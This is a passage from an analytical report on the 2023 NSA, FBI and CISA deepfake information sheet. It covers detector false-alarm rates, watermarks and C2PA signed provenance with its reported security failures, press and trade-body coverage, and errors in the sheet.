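Knowing a person's face may not help viewers spot a deepfake of them. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) found that viewers accepted 26.68 percent of manipulated clips as real overall, and 31.94 percent of those showing familiar celebrities. The same viewers identified human look-alikes 95.24 percent of the time. The fakes were older and easier to detect, and recognizing a celebrity is different from knowing a colleague, but an employee's confidence that they could tell their own boss from a fake deserves little weight.

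### When most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. If a company scans 10,000 recordings, 20 of them fake, with a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine files, it will flag about 19 fakes and 499 genuine recordings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Genuine | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
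| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 518 alarms are correct, or under 4 percent. The detector is still useful if the company has people to examine the flagged files, because it cuts the number to check from 10,000 to 518. Software that deleted every flagged file or accused its sender would do serious harm, since 499 of the alarms are false.

The same detector's alarms are far more reliable for files that already look suspicious. If half of those files were fake, 95 percent of the alarms would be right. When few files are fake, adding a second detector also helps. But even if it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, only about 42 percent of the files flagged by both would be fake. Detectors trained on the same collections tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.

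### Watermarks and signed records

An organization can also mark its genuine recordings before a fake appears. The agencies recommended doing this for high-priority individuals, with watermarks or the signed records that an Adobe-led group was promoting.

A watermark is a code hidden in the picture or sound. It can survive a screenshot or re-recording, but according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), it holds little data and attackers can sometimes remove or fake it. Some AI companies also watermark their models' output, but a forger can use a generator that adds no mark. Such a mark shows only that AI was involved, and Masnick (2026) points out that people have legitimate reasons to use AI, such as writing in a second language.

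C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a group of technology and media companies that publishes a standard for signed provenance records, known as Content Credentials. The process has five steps:

1. A camera or program writes a record, called a manifest, that states where the media came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved.
2. The device or program computes a hash of the media and includes it, which ties the record to that file.
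3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority links the key to a company or device.
4. It embeds the record in the file, and later editing programs that support the standard can add their own.
5. The recipient's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's trust list.

C2PA calls a record "valid" if it is intact, even if the signer is unknown, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the trust list. In principle, a valid signature proves that the protected data has not changed since signing and shows whose key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that it does not prove the record's statements are true. For example, a camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

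The NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts took the same view in their January 2025 guidance on the standard. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) compares the record to a nutrition label, which gives consumers information but leaves the decision to them. The guidance advises organizations to preserve metadata at every stage of their work and to decide whether to add records at capture, during editing or just before publication.

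### Why a missing record proves nothing

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip these records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal. The remedy in the January 2025 guidance is "Durable Content Credentials", which add a watermark and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a number calculated from the picture or sound. Software can recalculate it later to find the original record in a database. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the fingerprint tolerates small changes, so matches are probable instead of exact.

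A file without a record may be a forgery, a genuine photograph from an older camera, or a signed photograph that lost its record when someone sent it through an app. Its maker may also have left the record off on purpose. Masnick describes a filmmaker who wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but whose editing software could put her name in the file.

NSA and its partners wrote that a missing provenance record should not automatically make media less trustworthy. C2PA advises treating such content "cautiously", which is harmless if it means checking further, but would wrongly discredit most genuine files if it means assuming the content is fake.

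Marking media as genuine gives an executive only limited protection. According to the January 2025 guidance, if someone signs all their media, it becomes harder to pass off an unsigned fake as real. This works for official speeches, but a forger would do better to present the fake as a secret recording of a private conversation, where nobody would expect a signature.

### Adoption and security failures

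Adoption of the C2PA standard has grown since 2023. Leica released the first consumer camera with the standard a month after the information sheet appeared. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program, and Canon began offering a system for news organizations that month (Canon, 2026). LinkedIn and YouTube display the records, and The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July.

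Camera signing has a poor security record. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-made picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon suspended its signing service and moved to revoke the certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that the available tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so the forged picture still passed.

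In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the provenance standard and found that one tool still accepted a signature that another reported as invalid. They also replaced timestamps and changed the location in a Google Pixel photograph without the checking software detecting it. A signed image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

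They concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. One of them works at the NSA, which had proposed C2PA records for crime scene photography in its guidance 15 months earlier. The two positions are compatible only if organizations treat the technology as experimental. In its guidance, the NSA partly did this by calling C2PA an evolving standard.

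C2PA presents its conformance program as independent assurance that a product meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on companies' own reports. Later events support this criticism. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* showed an AI-made image that a checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the program's highest security rating. The same month, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* listed a medium-severity flaw in how Content Credentials software checks certificates.

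A company can still sign its official recordings, since this costs little and gives journalists something to check. But it should not release money or dismiss anyone just because a file has a valid signature. The safer part of the January 2025 guidance is its advice to keep originals in secure, preferably read-only storage. A company that has the full recording of a speech can expose a doctored version even if every signature has failed, but an archive won't help against a fake of an invented conversation.

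## How the sheet was received and used

Journalists covered the information sheet within days, and trade bodies passed it on to hospitals, water utilities and credit unions, but few of the journalists or trade bodies asked whether the recommended checks would work.

### Press coverage in September 2023

Each outlet tended to stress the part of the sheet closest to its readers' work. SecurityWeek's *US Agencies Publish Cybersecurity Report on Deepfake Threats* focused on the risks to organizations and cited the two impersonation attempts of May 2023 to show that these risks were "not just theoretical". Biometric Update's *US security agencies tout biometrics, liveness detection to defend against deepfakes* led with identity verification and liveness tests. Livesay (2023), in *NSA and partners issue guidance on 'synthetic media'*, presented the recommendations as advice for government and critical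 infrastructure owners.

The Washington Times (2023) opened with a forecast that criminals and intelligence services would make more use of deepfakes. This gave intelligence services more prominence than the sheet had. The agencies had reported limited signs of state use, and based their forecast on the tools reaching "less capable malicious cyber actors". The newspaper also misreported the case of the fake job applicants. It said attackers had used synthetic audio and video in interviews to steal personal information, but the applicants had stolen the information beforehand and used it to apply.

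Biometric Update and Industrial Cyber's *US federal agencies urge critical infrastructure firms to take note* both said that, according to the sheet, deepfake threats were increasing exponentially. The word "exponentially" comes from CISA's announcement. In the sheet, the agencies wrote that the scale of media manipulation had "dramatically increased", which is also vague but doesn't imply a particular kind of growth. Biometric Update added that the agencies considered organizations to be at greatest risk, despite the headlines about elections. The agencies made no such comparison and said only which threats organizations face most often.

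Some of the sheet's practical advice changed when others repeated it. Tech Newsday's *How to defend your organization against deepfake content* (2023), a checklist from IT World Canada, recommended tools that examine compression, reflections and shadows "in video communications". The agencies had recommended those tests for existing recordings. Compression is a particularly poor clue on a live call, because every video call is compressed and a bad connection makes the compression worse.

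Tech Newsday also recommended watermarks to stop people copying a company's promotional and training videos. A watermark can help identify a copy, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one. SecurityWeek made a similar mistake when it said that fakes are more realistic if the attacker has plenty of unwatermarked footage. Software can learn a face from watermarked footage too. The agencies recommended marking genuine media because it makes a fake harder to pass off as real.

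National Mortgage News' *Federal agencies warn of rising deepfake threats* quoted two company heads about the technology but not about the sheet's advice. Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia said that a hacker could manipulate a voice using seconds of audio. Yinglian Xie of DataVisor, a fraud prevention company, expected detection systems to improve significantly if developers trained them on real attacks. The article did not mention that the agencies had named DeepMedia in the sheet as the winner of an Air Force contract for deepfake detection.

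The nearest thing to an assessment of the sheet appeared in Industrial Cyber, where Eduardo Azanza, chief executive of the biometrics company Veridas, called its recommendations a promising step forward. He also warned of a "performance gap" in deepfake detection algorithms and urged buyers to choose products that independent evaluators had tested and certified. Azanza had a commercial interest, since the agencies were recommending the kind of product his company sells. But his warning was sound, and more useful than the sheet's list of suppliers, which included no performance figures.

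Apart from Azanza's comment, the coverage in SecurityWeek, Biometric Update, National Mortgage News, Industrial Cyber, Tech Newsday and The Washington Times restated the advice without judging it. None of the six outlets noted that the agencies had left out call-backs.

### Circulation by industry bodies

The American Hospital Association posted the executive summary by NSA, FBI and CISA on 13 September 2023, with the telephone number of its cybersecurity adviser. The same day, Health-ISAC, an organization that shares information about threats among its members, distributed the *HC3 Joint Sector Alert* (2023) to the health sector. The alert consisted of CISA's announcement with the sheet attached. Neither notice included guidance on how hospitals should apply the advice, for example when a caller who sounds like a doctor asks for a patient's records.

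The National Association of State Credit Union Supervisors reposted CISA's text and listed contacts for reporting an incident. These included the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, a small improvement because it was not listed in the sheet. The notice did not explain how a credit union should verify a member who calls to move money.

The Title Report, a trade publication for title insurers, also carried the announcement, as did CYNET CSIRT, the security response team of a Cypriot academic network. CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, repeated the NSA's press release instead. WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, summarized CISA's announcement and, like Biometric Update, attributed the claim of an exponential increase to the sheet.

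The sheet circulated widely for a voluntary document, well beyond the defense organizations for which the agencies mainly intended it. But reposting an announcement takes only a few minutes, so the reposts show that people in the industries it reached had a chance to read the advice, not that they followed it.

### Citation and use

Later writers mostly cited the sheet as evidence that deepfakes are dangerous. Workforce Bulletin, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, repeated its definition of deepfakes and its warning that free tools had flooded the market. The firm went further than the agencies by writing that impersonations had become impossible to detect with the naked eye or ear. The agencies advised examiners to look and listen first, because there may be obvious signs of manipulation.

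The Kantara Initiative, a group that works on identity standards, included the sheet on a reading list without comment. The other entry is the 2021 Department of Homeland Security paper that the agencies drew on for the sheet, so the two are not independent sources.

Research papers have cited the agencies just as briefly. *AWARE-NET* (Salman, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) cites the NSA's press release, not the sheet itself, as one of four sources for a sentence on the harms of deepfakes, including the threat to national security. The paper presents a detector that combines nine neural networks and does not test the agencies' recommendations. Its results are still relevant to anyone following the advice to use detection software, because the detector performed worse on unfamiliar material. Its AUC was above 99 percent on the two collections used to train it, but fell to 88.20 and 72.52 percent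 when it was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on.

*Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy paper, cites a 2023 Department of Defense document on fraud and phishing. This may well be the sheet, since the NSA is part of the department, but the citation is not enough to confirm it. The paper mainly proposes a ban covering several stages in the making and distribution of deepfakes. The agencies wrote only that trends in detection and authentication might eventually lead to policies requiring changes, and did not propose any legislation.

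Fordham University's *Deepfake Threats in Cybersecurity* (2025) was the clearest attempt to turn the sheet into instructions. Published almost two years after the sheet, it summarized the sheet along with advice from the University of Florida. Fordham's security office then recommended verifying sensitive requests by more than one method, such as following a video call with a phone call, and using known, trusted channels for high-value communications. The sheet lacks these checks, so Fordham's advice on impersonated callers is better.

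Fordham's summary is less careful elsewhere. It lists fabricated evidence among the risks in the sheet, but the agencies did not discuss that risk. It also recommends detection software and gives Microsoft Video Authenticator as an example. The agencies had mentioned that product as one Microsoft introduced before the 2020 US elections. By August 2025 it was a poor first choice, because detectors trained on old fakes perform badly on new ones.

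None of these reposts and citations describes an organization changing a procedure because of the sheet. Even Fordham's page only gives advice, and does not show that the university's finance staff now call people back. The agencies gave an email address for feedback but did not ask organizations to report whether they had adopted the recommendations.

There is little independent expert criticism of the sheet itself, but more criticism of relying on detectors in general. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* argues that the controls that have stopped deepfake fraud in documented cases are procedural, such as call-backs on known numbers, challenge questions and separate channels for authorizing a payment. This is a fair objection to the order of the agencies' recommendations, which begin with choosing technology and cover planning and training much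 later.

### Mistakes in the document

The sheet contains several mistakes that a reader can find by comparing its passages and references. The table lists six, including two about C2PA and the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI).

| Statement in the sheet | Problem | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft released a tool called "About this Image" in 2023 | The reference is to Google's announcement of its own tool | None, because the tool is not among the recommendations |
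| CAI has "several hundred members" | A later passage gives it "more than 1,000 private companies" | None, because membership does not show how many companies sign their media |
| C2PA stands for "Coalition for Content Providence and Authenticity" | The word is "Provenance", as in the executive summary | None |
| Microsoft, Intel and Google have fielded detection tools | The only Google example is a collection of fake videos for research | Slight, because it exaggerates the choice of tools |
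| An MIT course explains how to "counteract information created by AI" | The title in the references has "misinformation" | None |
| A Columbia Law School blog is a good source on company policies | The reference leads to the blog's home page, not to an article | Readers cannot tell which advice the agencies meant |

The two figures for CAI may come from different dates or different ways of counting. The agencies also wrote that CAI had developed C2PA, but then quoted a more accurate description of C2PA as a merger of CAI's work with Project Origin, an initiative by Microsoft and the BBC.

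Two news sites repeated some of these errors. Biometric Update copied "Content Providence" and the claim about Google's detection tool, and Tech Newsday copied the title about counteracting information. But Biometric Update corrected, without comment, a worse error, the statement that liveness tests are "powered by" injection techniques.

The sheet's layout causes more trouble than its spelling. The agencies listed passive detection, which is for existing recordings, under real-time verification. This may be why Tech Newsday recommended passive detection tests for live calls. The advice on planning, reporting and training is also oddly placed under the heading "Protect public data of high-priority individuals". The sentence just before it, about minimizing the impact of deepfakes, looks like it was meant to be the heading of a third recommendation, and the NSA's press release treats planning,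 reporting and training as a separate group. A company that isn't worried about fake videos of its executives could skip the section and miss the advice on training staff.

### Named companies and tools

Besides the three suppliers of liveness tests, the agencies mentioned products or projects from DeepMedia, Microsoft, Intel, Google and NVIDIA. A disclaimer on the last page states that naming a company does not imply endorsement and that nobody may use the guidance for advertising.

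The sheet's list of suppliers can save a buyer time, but the agencies did not compare the products or explain how they chose the companies. They wrote that Intel's FakeCatcher "detects fake videos", citing only Intel's announcement and giving no error rate. They reported that GPTZero, a program that looks for machine-written text, had more than a million users, which indicates popularity rather than accuracy. They also warned that such programs can mistake human writing for AI writing.

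The disclaimer on the sheet's last page has little effect when journalists name companies without repeating it, as Biometric Update did with all three liveness companies. Readers could easily mistake a mention in an NSA document for a recommendation.

The agencies pointed analysts to free tools, including code on GitHub, a browser plug-in and an "unofficial" repository for a deepfake detection competition. They did not advise checking the software before installing it, or finding out whether a plug-in sends images to its maker. For the operators of sensitive government networks, who were among the intended readers, this omission is more serious than the wrong name for C2PA. Their own security rules probably restrict such software, but a small contractor may have no such rules.

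### Archived, but not replaced

CISA now labels its September 2023 announcement of the sheet "Archived Content" and warns that archived information "may not reflect current policy or programs". This wording is standard across CISA's archive, so it does not mean that anyone at the agency has reviewed the sheet and found it outdated. The sheet itself, still marked version 1.0, does not carry the warning, so someone who follows the Kantara Initiative's link straight to the PDF will not see it.

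As of December 2026 there was no sign that the agencies had revised or replaced the sheet. The January 2025 guidance updated only the material on provenance. The list of suppliers and the survey of detection tools are therefore more than three years old, and the PDF does not mark which entries are out of date.

The FBI has since advised individuals, rather than organizations, to verify requests through trusted numbers and official websites and to agree on codewords with relatives. The advice appears in *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet it produced with the ABA Foundation, the charitable arm of the American Bankers Association.
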